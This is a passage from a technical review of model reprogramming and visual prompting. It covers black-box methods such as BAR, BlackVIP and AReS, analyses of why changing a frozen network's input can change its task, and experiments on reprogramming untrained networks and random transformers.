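| Clarifai, indecent pictures | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.8 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.3 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

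The autism test set contained only 104 people, so each of those scores has a standard error of nearly five points. The rise from 48% to 68% is probably real, but the services' scores are too close to rank them.

The Microsoft counts exactly match one pass over the 930 training pictures. With 20 pictures per step and ten random directions per step, training took 47 steps and measured the loss along 470 directions. The finished frame is its random starting values plus some combination of those directions, so training set at most 470 numbers, far fewer than the frame's size suggests. This doesn't prove that the traffic-sign network could already recognise autism, since Li and colleagues needed only 750 random directions to teach an untrained network to read digits.

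### Were the image features useful?

A good autism score is doubtful evidence that features learned from ImageNet's photographs are general enough to apply to brain correlations. In *ASD-DiagNet*, a much simpler classifier, a support vector machine with no pretrained network, reached 68.3% on essentially the same data, using the correlations between the same number of brain regions. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dong, Batalle and Deprez, 2025) compared five kinds of classifier on 870 people from this collection. All scored around 70%, with no significant differences between them.

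So the correlations contain a signal that many methods can detect, and reprogramming detects about as much of it as the others. A shortage of data alone can't explain fine-tuning's 53%, because the support vector machine had no more data. The frozen network did contribute computation, since the frame is the same for everyone, but that computation needn't depend on anything learned from photographs. An indecency filter and a traffic-sign classifier performed about equally well, which also suggests that the source task mattered little.

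Retinas and skin are closer to ordinary photographs, and here there is better evidence that learned features help. *Transfusion* (2019) raised the question of how much medical classifiers really reuse features from ImageNet. A pretrained network might do well just because its weights have a suitable size and spread. To separate these explanations, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, started networks in three ways: with ordinary random weights, with random weights that had the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained ones, and with the pretrained weights themselves. They then trained all the weights on the medical task. These are their results for ResNet 50, each on a scale where 1 is perfect:

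| Data | Pictures | Random | Random, matched mean and variance | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

Pretraining helped most on skin lesions, which were the pictures most like ImageNet by the researchers' measure. Matching only the mean and variance of the pretrained weights gave almost none of the benefit there, so the network must have used what the individual weights had learned. With hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays, pretraining made hardly any difference. Vision transformers benefited more from pretraining than convolutional networks.

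This makes it plausible that BAR also used learned features for images of skin and retinas. But the evidence is indirect, because Matsoukas and colleagues let the weights change, while BAR keeps them fixed. Tsai and colleagues mapped the network's internal features and found the seven kinds of lesion mixed together before reprogramming and clearly separated afterwards. However, they made these maps from training pictures, so the separation could partly reflect fitting those pictures. Reprogramming the same networks with random weights would have been a more direct test.

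### Letting a small network draw the prompt

The noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of adjustable values, so one remedy is to adjust fewer of them. *BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network, the Coordinator, to produce a different prompt for each picture. Its frozen encoder, which was trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, turns the picture into a list of features. A small trained decoder combines these with a learned vector for the task and generates a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. Only about 9,000 numbers are trainable, compared with 69,000 for a learned border.

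The researchers estimated slopes by moving all the trainable numbers φ in both directions at once:

slope for φᵢ ≈ (L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)) / (2cΔᵢ)

Here L is the loss, c is a small constant, and Δ is a list of random numbers, for example 1s and −1s. This takes two runs per example, however long the list is. To smooth out the noise, each update keeps part of the previous step and measures the slope at the point that part alone would reach.

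Oh and colleagues tested BlackVIP on CLIP with 16 training pictures per class. The average in the table covers 14 datasets.

| Method | House numbers | Satellite images | Counting objects | Flowers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 18.1 | 47.9 | 14.5 | 71.3 | 57.6 |
| BAR | 34.9 | 77.2 | 18.7 | 71.2 | 61.4 |
| Border, without gradients | 29.3 | 70.9 | 25.8 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| BlackVIP | 44.3 | 73.1 | 36.8 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
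| Border, with gradients | 60.4 | 90.8 | 40.8 | 86.9 | 71.1 |

BlackVIP beat zero-shot CLIP on 13 of the 14 datasets, but 84% of its total gain came from house numbers, satellite images and object counting. It gained nothing on flowers, where a border trained with gradients gained more than 15 points, so a good program existed but BlackVIP's gradient-free search failed to find it.

The Coordinator also makes it harder to tell where a skill came from. When Oh and colleagues replaced its pretrained encoder with an untrained one, accuracy on satellite images fell from 73.1% to 49.5%, barely above zero-shot CLIP. The method therefore relied on what a second network had learned about images, and that network processes the picture before CLIP does. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024) describes a later version that replaces the encoder with simple statistics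 of the picture, so less outside knowledge can enter.

### Using fewer queries

Later researchers mostly tried to make better use of each query. *Query Efficient Black-Box Visual Prompting with Subspace Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search for visual prompts to a small set of directions learned beforehand. *ZIP* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts a compact prompt on the text side of CLIP.

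Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOMP*, compared several methods with the same budget of 5,000 loss measurements, each on a whole batch of pictures. Over 13 datasets, unprompted CLIP averaged 57.3%, BAR 56.2%, BlackVIP 58.9% and ZIP 62.2%. Their own method starts with a very restricted prompt and adds adjustable numbers later. It averaged 68.2%, but it places vectors inside CLIP's layers, which a service that accepts only pictures and text doesn't allow.

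AReS, the method Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, avoids repeated queries by sending each training picture to the service once and recording the probabilities it returns. It trains a linear layer on a local, frozen network to match those probabilities, then reprograms the local network with a learned border, using exact gradients. On ten datasets with CLIP as the service, AReS averaged 65.4% accuracy with about 20,000 queries in total, compared with 62.9% for BlackVIP with 754 million. At the $1.20 per thousand queries that Oh and colleagues assumed, BlackVIP would cost about $90,000 per dataset.

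Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on newer kinds of service, namely LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They used satellite images, with 16 training pictures per class.

| Method | LLaVA accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.1 | 59.4 | $14.60 | – |
| BAR | 34.1 | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 |
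| BlackVIP | 39.4 | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 |
| AReS | 73.1 | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 |
| Reprogramming with gradients | 91.3 | – | – | – |

They suggest that GPT-4o ignores small changes to pixels, and that such changes disturb the link between vision and language in LLaVA. But in the last row, an input program trained with gradients raised LLaVA's accuracy to 91.3%, while BlackVIP made no progress with about ten million queries. LLaVA could be reprogrammed very well, so the problem was BlackVIP's search. Nobody can check whether the same is true of GPT-4o, because its gradients are not available. Judging by the costs, BlackVIP had only about 48,000 training queries on GPT-4o.

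AReS does much better, but its final answers come from the local network, so its 87.2% doesn't measure what GPT-4o can do. The local network reached 80.1% with a border and a trained linear layer, without querying any service. The quality of the service's answers also mattered surprisingly little. One version of CLIP classified only 32.6% of the satellite images correctly, yet a local network trained to imitate it reached 81.9% after reprogramming.

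## Why changing the input can change the task

A fixed frame around a picture holds no information about that picture, yet it can make a photograph classifier recognize digits. It does this by changing how the frozen layers respond to the picture, starting with the first layer.

### Biases that move together

Adding a program P to the input, as with the 2018 frame, has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases from b to b + AP, where A is the layer's weight matrix. This gives less freedom than training the biases directly, because the same P determines the change in every unit's bias. The small network of the first section has two ReLU units with biases 0 and −1, and changing p moves both biases by the same amount. Setting them separately to 1 and −5 would make the network output "yes" for every input, which no value of p can do.

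Changing a ReLU unit's bias can change what the unit detects. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(t + c), where t measures the amount of ink in some part of a digit, from 0 to 4, and c is the program's contribution. At c = 0 the unit outputs t, and at c = −4 it always outputs 0. At c = −2 it outputs 0 unless t exceeds 2, so it detects heavy strokes. The layers above can use this new distinction, even though the weights that define t haven't changed.

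### The limit for a linear network

An entirely linear network maps an input x to the logits Vx + c. Adding a program P to the input adds the same vector, VP, to the logits for every x, so the program can only bias the output toward or away from particular classes.

Shifting a linear network's logits by the same amount for every input can still raise accuracy. Suppose the network answers "8" whenever the logit for 8 exceeds the logit for 3. If the 8 logit minus the 3 logit is 5 and 6 for two images of a 3, and 7 and 8 for two images of an 8, the network labels all four images "8". A program that lowers this difference by 6.5 corrects both mistakes. But if the differences are 5 and 7 for the 3s, and 6 and 8 for the 8s, no shift gets more than three of the four right.

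Making the program larger does not remove this limit. With 1,000 classes, VP is a list of 1,000 numbers, and only the differences between them affect the answer. The 265,851 trained numbers of the 2018 frame would therefore act as at most 999. A program can do more only in a network where its effect depends on the picture.

### Where the border meets the picture

In a convolutional network, non-linear units help only if some of them take input from both the border and the picture. Many such networks, including the ResNets, end by averaging their features over all positions and applying a linear layer. If no unit before the averaging took input from both, the logits would be the sum of a part from the picture and a part from the border. The border's part would be the same for every picture, so the limit for linear networks would apply again.

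Units before the final linear step therefore have to combine the digit with the frame around it. A unit in the first layer of 3-by-3 filters takes input from a patch 3 pixels wide, and each further layer widens the patch by 2. Without pooling or larger strides, a unit centred on a 28-pixel digit would need about 14 layers before its patch reached the frame. Pooling reduces that number considerably, and a fully connected hidden layer combines all positions at once. In a transformer, attention can combine a prompt with the rest of the input from the first layer on, though it has its own limits.

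### When one change suits every example

A program also has to suit all the examples at once. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, analysed this condition by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation:

loss with P ≈ loss without P + g · P

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the frame's pixels, averaged over the examples. Each value in the frame must lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice under this approximation is −1 where g is positive and 1 where it is negative, which lowers the loss by the sum of the absolute values in g.

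That sum is large only if the gradients of different examples don't cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure this by the gradient alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a list. Take a frame of two pixels and two examples with gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their average is (1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 3, as does each gradient, so r = 1. Setting both pixels to −1 lowers both losses by 3. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, 1) instead, the average is (0, 1) and r = 1/3. Whatever the first pixel does for one example it undoes for the other, so only the second is of any use, and the average loss falls by 1.

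Alignment is complete when no pixel has slopes of opposite sign across examples. Zheng and colleagues write that orthogonal gradients (gradients at right angles) are enough, and that random gradients are likely to be orthogonal when there are many pixels. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and completely aligned, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal and give r = 0.5. If the gradient entries are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, r is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of examples, regardless of the number of pixels.

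### Fourteen attempts at reprogramming

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on 14 combinations of network and task. They used AlexNet, the newer EfficientNet and a small convolutional network called CWNet. Each program was a frame trained on 5,000 examples, and they matched the labels arbitrarily. The table gives the results for AlexNet in per cent.

| AlexNet trained on | New task | Accuracy without program | Accuracy with program | Alignment before training | Alignment after training |
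|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 2.5 | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | Arabic digits (MNIST) | 11.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 12.8 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 9.9 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Nothing (random weights) | Arabic digits | 11.8 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nothing (random weights) | Chinese digits | 9.0 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

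Reprogramming did not work better when the original and new tasks were similar. A network that could read handwritten Chinese digits was almost useless for reading Arabic ones, while a network trained on photographs reached 90% accuracy. CWNet also failed to go from Chinese to Arabic digits, with 19.1% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when a large network has learned something complex and the new task is simple.

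The training images may also be part of the reason. The researchers padded the digits with blank margins, so the networks trained on them were never trained to respond to anything in the area where the frame goes. ImageNet photographs fill the whole input. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, while the digit sets have ten, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the number of classes matters.

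Across the 14 tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with alignment after training. Its correlation with alignment before training was not statistically significant, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits started with alignment above 92% and still failed.

The high correlation therefore can't be used to choose a network in advance, because by the time we can measure the alignment, we can also measure the accuracy. Some of the correlation may even be a result of success. Examples that the system classifies correctly and confidently have almost no gradient, so in a successful run a few mistakes supply nearly all of g, and a few gradients cancel less than thousands do.

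Larger frames also helped. Widening the framed area from 64 to 224 pixels raised AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST from 76.5% to 90.1%, and EfficientNet's from 70.6% to 90.6%. The straight-line approximation predicts that more pixels help, but its numerical predictions are unreliable for changes this large, since with enough pixels it would predict a negative loss, which is impossible.

### Why a falling loss is not enough

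The limit for linear networks explains how gradients can agree so well at the start of a run that fails. In a linear network, the average gradient depends only on the difference between the network's average prediction for each class and how often that class occurs. If the network labels nearly every digit "hen", almost all the gradients push the "hen" prediction down, so they agree, and the frame can lower the loss a great deal. Once the average predictions match the class frequencies, the average gradient is zero. Because the loss of a linear network is a bowl-shaped function of the program, no program can reach a lower loss than this, even if the network still classifies digits no better than chance.

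Something similar probably happened with the networks trained on Chinese digits. Zheng and colleagues found that, before reprogramming, these networks put nearly all the Arabic digits into a few classes. The gradients aligned because they pointed away from those classes, which doesn't help to tell the digits apart.

To separate 3s from 8s, the same change to the frame has to push 3s towards one label and 8s towards another. The logits must therefore respond to the frame differently for a 3 than for an 8, which cannot happen in a linear network. A good candidate for reprogramming is a network whose responses to the frame vary between pictures but still combine to lower the loss on nearly every example.

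### The neural tangent kernel

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, study those responses with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel for two examples is the dot product of their gradients, taken of the network's output rather than its loss, with respect to all the trainable parameters. It measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for the other. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so a formula can give the result of training.

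For N examples, the kernel values form an N-by-N matrix, whose eigenvalues measure how easily training can fit different patterns of answers. If two examples have identical gradients, every training step changes their outputs by the same amount, so training can never pull them apart, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Chung and colleagues show that

training error ≤ σ / (σ + λ) × average squared size of the labels

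where λ is the smallest eigenvalue and σ is a constant that discourages large parameters. A large λ guarantees a small error on the training data. If λ is zero, the guarantee is no better than what one gets by always answering zero.

The kernel of a reprogrammed system is the sum of two parts, one from the input program and one from the output mapping. Under further assumptions, both parts have larger eigenvalues when the frozen network's kernel has larger eigenvalues on its source data. Chung and colleagues use this to explain why networks that do well on their source task are easier to reprogram. They concede that there is no practical way to check the assumption they need for the input part.

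In any case, the result about the input part is trivial for a fixed frame. Its lower bound on the eigenvalues is a product, and one factor is the smallest eigenvalue of the input program's own kernel, calculated without the frozen network. A frame changes every example in the same way, so this factor is zero when there are two or more examples. The lower bound is then zero too, which holds for every kernel. As in the linear case, all the differences between examples have to come from the frozen network.

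The experiments fit this reading. Chung and colleagues reprogrammed small networks, trained on ten ImageNet classes, to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. As the input program, they used either a border of 1,344 numbers or a fully connected layer with about 5.3 million weights. The layer can treat each picture differently and is itself a sizeable trained network. Accuracy was between 38% and 48% with the layer and between 7% and 16% with the border, compared with 10% for guessing.

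Chung and colleagues also made the frozen networks deeper, which raised the smallest eigenvalue. They report that the loss on the target task fell as predicted for two of the three designs, but their figures only weakly support this. For one of the two, ResNet with the trained layer, the loss on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 1.49 to 1.54. For the other, VGG with a border, the loss fell from 18.4 to 5.9, but accuracy also fell, from 14% to 10%. A loss of 5.9 is still far worse than the 2.3 obtained by giving all ten classes equal probability.

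The border did much better with CLIP in front of the small network. As extra layers raised accuracy on the source task from 52% to 65%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the border showed no clear trend, going from 46.6% to 50.1%, 49.5% and then 48.0%.

### The Voice2Series bound

Yang and colleagues tried to limit the target error directly in their work on reprogramming speech networks. Their formula is

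target error ≤ source error + 2√K × W₁

The error for one example is the straight-line distance between the network's list of probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The source error is the average over the network's original task, and the target error is the average over the new task with the program in place. K is the number of source labels. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of logits from source examples and from reprogrammed target examples. It is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

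Besides giving the source error a name, the theorem assumes that:

- each target class has a source label of its own;
- the target loss equals the source loss once the labels are translated;
- the program is the best one available;
- source and target examples are drawn independently.

The experiments depart from the assumption about labels, since they assign several spoken words to each class.

A more serious problem is that the formula can't hold as stated, because W₁ compares the clouds without regard to which point belongs to which class. Suppose the target task consists of the source task's own recordings with the labels for "yes" and "no" swapped, and the network ignores the part of the input where the program goes. The two clouds are identical, so W₁ is zero. If the network is nearly perfect on its source task, the formula implies almost no error, but the system gets nearly every "yes"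 and "no" wrong. The swapped cats and dogs in the experiment by Bahng and colleagues were a milder case of this problem.

The proof compares each target example with an independently drawn source example but wrongly treats the two as having the same label. Even two examples drawn independently from the same data often belong to different classes, so the network's outputs for them differ although the distance between the clouds is zero. Comparing the clouds one class at a time would avoid this error, provided the matched classes were equally common in both tasks.

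Even if the formula were correct, it would be much too loose to predict success. The speech network has 35 labels, so 2√K is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues estimated the distance with a cruder approximation that takes less computation, which averaged 1.83 over their 30 datasets for the best network. With a source error of 0.17, the limit comes to about 21.8. The error cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), so this limit rules out no possible error. Chung and colleagues also describe it as rough.

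The distance itself tracked accuracy surprisingly well, however. These are the averages for the seven speech networks that Yang and colleagues compared:

| Network | Source accuracy (%) | Distance | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 96.9 | 1.83 | 89.4 |
| The same with a U-Net | 96.9 | 1.87 | 87.4 |
| ResNet | 96.4 | 1.89 | 87.0 |
| Temporal convolution network | 96.9 | 1.90 | 86.2 |
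| VGGish, trained from scratch | 95.4 | 4.72 | 67.0 |
| VGGish, pretrained on AudioSet | 95.2 | 4.96 | 62.8 |
| OpenL3 | 92.3 | 5.31 | 60.3 |

Ranking the models by distance gives the same order as ranking them by target accuracy. VGGish classified spoken words almost as accurately as the other models but did far worse after reprogramming, and the distance reflects this much more clearly than source accuracy does. But the distance, like the alignment after training, is measured on a finished program. Training rewards the program for producing confident scores for the right words, so a successful program makes the target logits look like those of speech.

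### Separating the two ends

Ye and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of services that return only labels, make no attempt to characterise the frozen network. They ask instead how much the input program and the output mapping can each contribute. The best system of a given kind can fall short of the best possible classifier in two ways, and they prove that these account for the whole gap:

- The frozen network gives the same label to inputs from different target classes, so no relabelling can separate them.
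- The labels do contain the necessary information, but the permitted output mappings can't use it.

The small network has an example of each. It can't separate (1, 0) from (0, 1), and it can't compute XNOR unless the output mapping swaps "yes" and "no".

Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a system trained on a finite number of examples can perform than the best system of its kind. For programs added to the input of a fully connected ReLU network, the number of examples needed to keep this gap small grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the program times the number of layers, plus a term for the output mapping. For one artificial family of tasks, they prove that any learning method needs examples for both the program and the output mapping.

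For real frames, this limit is as loose as the one for speech. Even if the network behind the 2018 frame had been linear, 265,851 trained numbers and 60,000 digits would give a limit of about 100 on a difference between error rates, which can't exceed 1. The frame did almost equally well on training and test digits. We can't use the formula to explain why such a large program overfitted so little, because it allows for the worst possible data and counts every pixel at full value.

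In a smaller experiment, Ye and colleagues could track everything the data contributed. They took two frozen networks trained to read upright digits and used them to classify sideways digits as odd or even. The input program could only choose one of four rotations, which takes 2 bits, and the output mapping could assign each of the ten labels to odd or even, which takes 10 more.

With both choices available, 50 examples were enough to reduce the error to 1.0% on one network and 0.6% on the other. Without the rotation, it was still 40% and 35% after 3,200 examples. With the rotation but a mapping that could only split the labels at a single cut-off, it was 36% and 34%. Untrained networks with the same two choices were wrong 44% and 51% of the time. Twelve bits can't describe what digits look like, so the skill must have been in the trained networks already, which makes this a clear case of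 elicitation.

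## What happens with untrained networks

An untrained network has only its random starting weights, so it has no learned knowledge for an input program to use. If an input program makes such a network classify handwritten digits, everything specific to digits must have come from the labelled examples used to train the program. The network can contribute only general computation, which depends on its design and its random weights. Comparing trained and untrained networks of the same design should therefore show how much reprogramming relies on earlier learning. The comparison is easy to get wrong, though, because a network can be hard to reprogram for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

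### Random weights in the 2018 experiments

Elsayed and colleagues gave their six image classifiers random weights and trained a frame for MNIST on each, as they had done for the trained versions. Five scored between 10% and 45%. Guessing gets about 10%, and the trained versions had scored 95% or more. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, scored 93.3%, less than two points below its trained version.

"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" concluded that the task a network originally learned is important for reprogramming. The result surprised the researchers because earlier work had suggested that random networks have a rich structure that a program might use. They also offered a simpler explanation, that the random weights may have been badly scaled. As with CIFAR-10, they couldn't tell whether good frames existed.

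The one success favours the more mundane explanation, that the signals are badly scaled. The two ResNets that failed are deeper versions of the one that worked, and scaling problems get worse with depth. Over 50 layers, a signal that shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each layer ends up at less than a fifty-millionth of its original size, and one that grows by a factor of 1.4 at each layer ends up about 20 million times as large. Either way, the frame is very hard to train, regardless of what the network might be able to compute.

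### Setting the batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep signals at a reasonable size. Each layer subtracts a stored mean from its input and rescales the result using a stored variance, both collected during training. In an untrained network the mean and variance are usually 0 and 1. Englert and Lazić pointed out that with these defaults the network behaves as if it had no batch normalisation.

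To fix this, they passed a single batch of 50 pictures of pure noise through each random network so the layers could record the means and variances, then froze everything. The weights were still random, and noise contains no information about digits or photographs.

They trained programs for MNIST in two ways. One was the familiar frame. The other enlarged the digit to fill the whole picture and blended it with the program:

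input = v × digit + (1 − v) × program

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The first two columns of figures come from Elsayed and colleagues. The others are averages over five random networks, using a digit about a tenth as wide as the picture for the frame and v = 0.046 for the blend.

| Network | Trained, frame | Untrained, frame | Untrained with noise batch, frame | Untrained with noise batch, blend |
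|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 18.6 | – | – |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 11.4 | – | – |
| ResNet 50 | – | – | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| EfficientNet B0 | – | – | 88.5 | 91.8 |

When the researchers used the blend, five of the six random networks came within ten points of typical trained ones. EfficientNet B0 reached 95.1% when the digit made up nearly half of the blend. So most of the 2018 failures don't show that reprogramming needs a trained network.

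However, the evidence that batch normalisation made the difference is indirect. Englert and Lazić did not report any runs with the default values, and their code, random weights and training schedule all differed from those used in 2018. Much of the improvement came from blending instead of framing. With a frame, their version of ResNet V2 50 did 16 points worse than the untrained one in the earlier experiments, so the stored means and variances can't be the only thing that matters.

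Chance also affected the results. With a large digit in the frame, EfficientNet averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points, because training produced a good program for some of the random networks and nothing useful for others.

MNIST is also an easy test. The linear classifier, which uses no network, scored 92.8% on it, and only EfficientNet beat that. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the same blend gave 75.6% for EfficientNet and between 43% and 63% for the other five. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, all six scored between 70% and 77%. Elsayed and colleagues didn't use either dataset, so there are no comparable figures for trained networks.

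### A proof for two-layer networks

Englert and Lazić also proved that some random networks can be reprogrammed almost perfectly. Their network takes d input values and has k ReLU units:

N(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

Each entry of the input weights wⱼ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The width k must be at most d.

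The task is a simplified version of telling apart two black-and-white pictures under heavy noise. One class has a pattern φ with d entries, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the other has the opposite pattern, −φ. To make an example, one picks a class at random, multiplies its pattern by a scale factor ρ, and flips the sign of each entry with probability 1/2 − τ. If τ = 0.1, each entry's sign matches the class's pattern 60% of the time. The sign of the network's output determines which class it predicts.

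The theorem describes what happens as d grows. Suppose k grows like dᵃ, ρ grows no faster than dᵇ, and τ shrinks towards zero no faster than 1/dᶜ, where the exponents lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

b < 1 − a/2 and c < a/2.

Then, for large enough d, some program p brings the expected accuracy of N(x + p) arbitrarily close to 100%. The examples can be noisier if the network is wider, and ρ can be larger if the network is narrower.

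The proof constructs the program:

1. Call a unit helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, which means that it pushes the output in the right direction when it responds to a class pattern. About half of the random units are helpful.
2. Choose a bias of 0 for every helpful unit and a large negative bias for every unhelpful one.
3. Find a p that produces these biases, by solving wⱼ · p = bias for every unit. With at least as many input values as units, this is possible with probability 1.
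4. Show that the helpful units together come close to computing φ · x, which usually has the right sign, and that the negative biases nearly silence the others.

A network with three inputs and three units shows how this works. Take φ in the direction (1, 1, 1), and ignore the scaling of the weights:

| Unit | Output weight | Input weights | Helpful? | Bias from the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
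| A | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | yes | 0 |
| B | −1 | (−1, 0, −1) | yes | 0 |
| C | −1 | (0, 0, 4) | no | −4 |

Without a program, the input (1, 1, 1) makes A output 3 and C output 4, so the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. The program p = (1, 0, −1) produces the biases in the last column. It changes the input to (2, 1, 0), so C outputs 0 and the total is 3. The opposite pattern, (−1, −1, −1), gives a total of −2 with or without the program, which is correct.

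Unlike the single number p in the small network of the first section, this program can set every bias separately.

The theorem doesn't show that a random network has any skill at the task, because the program depends on φ, the solution to the task. Anyone who knows φ can classify the examples directly by computing φ · x. The random units only provide directions, from which the program selects the useful ones. The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find such a program.

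### When training makes reprogramming fail

In the same setting, training a network can make it impossible to reprogram for some tasks. Englert and Lazić assume that the original training data are orthogonally separable, meaning that any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a dot product of zero or less. They prove that very long training in very small steps then turns every unit that still affects the output towards one of two directions, v₊ or v₋. The units no longer point in many random directions, and the network's answer depends on whether v₊ · x or v₋ · x is larger, with negative values counted as zero.

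A program adds one constant to v₊ · x and another to v₋ · x. If the new task has its labels the wrong way round for this network, "plus" examples tend to score higher on v₋ than "minus" examples do. Shifting the two scores can't reverse that order, so at least one class comes out almost entirely wrong. The limit is

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × exp(−2dτ²c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋, and is negative for such tasks. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.05 and c = −0.5, no program can get more than 50.0002%.

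Swapping the two output labels would remove this obstacle, and the theorem applies only when the labels are chosen before the task is known. The result closely resembles the CLIP-era experiment with cats and dogs, in which a border could not make up for swapped labels. It is purely theoretical, and Englert and Lazić leave it to others to check whether long training has this effect in practice.

### Random transformers

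Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave untrained networks more freedom at both ends. They froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random values and trained only the vectors for each token and each position in the text, and the final layer that turns the network's output into scores for the next token. They tried four tasks:

- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199;
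- finding a marker that appeared earlier in a sequence of up to 30 markers and values, and giving the value that followed it;
- adding two ten-digit numbers, written with their digits in reverse order;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

All the networks had two layers. The table gives median test accuracies over ten runs, in per cent. Width is the number of values in each internal vector. The last column gives an LSTM's accuracies for comparison.

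| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Finding a value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 | 99.5 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Brackets | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The trained input and output layers could not have done all this alone. As with the DNA letters, each token has a fixed vector, so the frozen layers have to match a marker with its earlier copy. Zhong and Andreas saw that in the first layer, each value attended to the marker before it, and in the second, the final marker attended to the matching value. Fully trained transformers often use the same two steps.

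Training only the output layer was not enough for any of the tasks, although it reached 92.3% accuracy on brackets. Training only the input vectors gave 100% accuracy on every task except remainders. On remainders, it got 68.3% of the training examples right but only 1.2% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the training examples.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before any training. This seems right for general operations such as comparing and copying tokens, but less so for whole tasks. When the token vectors and output layer were trained on remainders, the vectors for the numbers arranged themselves in circles, like the hours on a clock face. The random layers contain no information about the order of the 199 arbitrary symbols, so that order must have come from the training examples. The token vectors and output layer could store it in their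 more than 400,000 adjustable numbers.

A further experiment measured how much a network can store when only its two ends are trained. The researchers assigned a random answer between 1 and 512 to each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers in that range, and trained transformers of width 128 to memorise them. A transformer whose middle layers were random and frozen learned 4.5% of the pairs, or about 107,000 bits. Because the answers were random, the network could only have learned them during this training. Training only the two ends was less efficient than full training, storing 0.4 bits per trained parameter compared with 2.9.

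### Soft prompts on untrained networks

A soft prompt gives less freedom than a new vector for every token, since it leaves the example's tokens unchanged. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that soft prompts can turn even untrained networks, especially transformers, into good predictors of coin flips. The transformer had one attention layer of width 128, so a prompt of six vectors, one of the lengths used, contains 768 adjustable numbers. Six ordinary tokens, each standing for heads or tails, allow only 64 different prompts.

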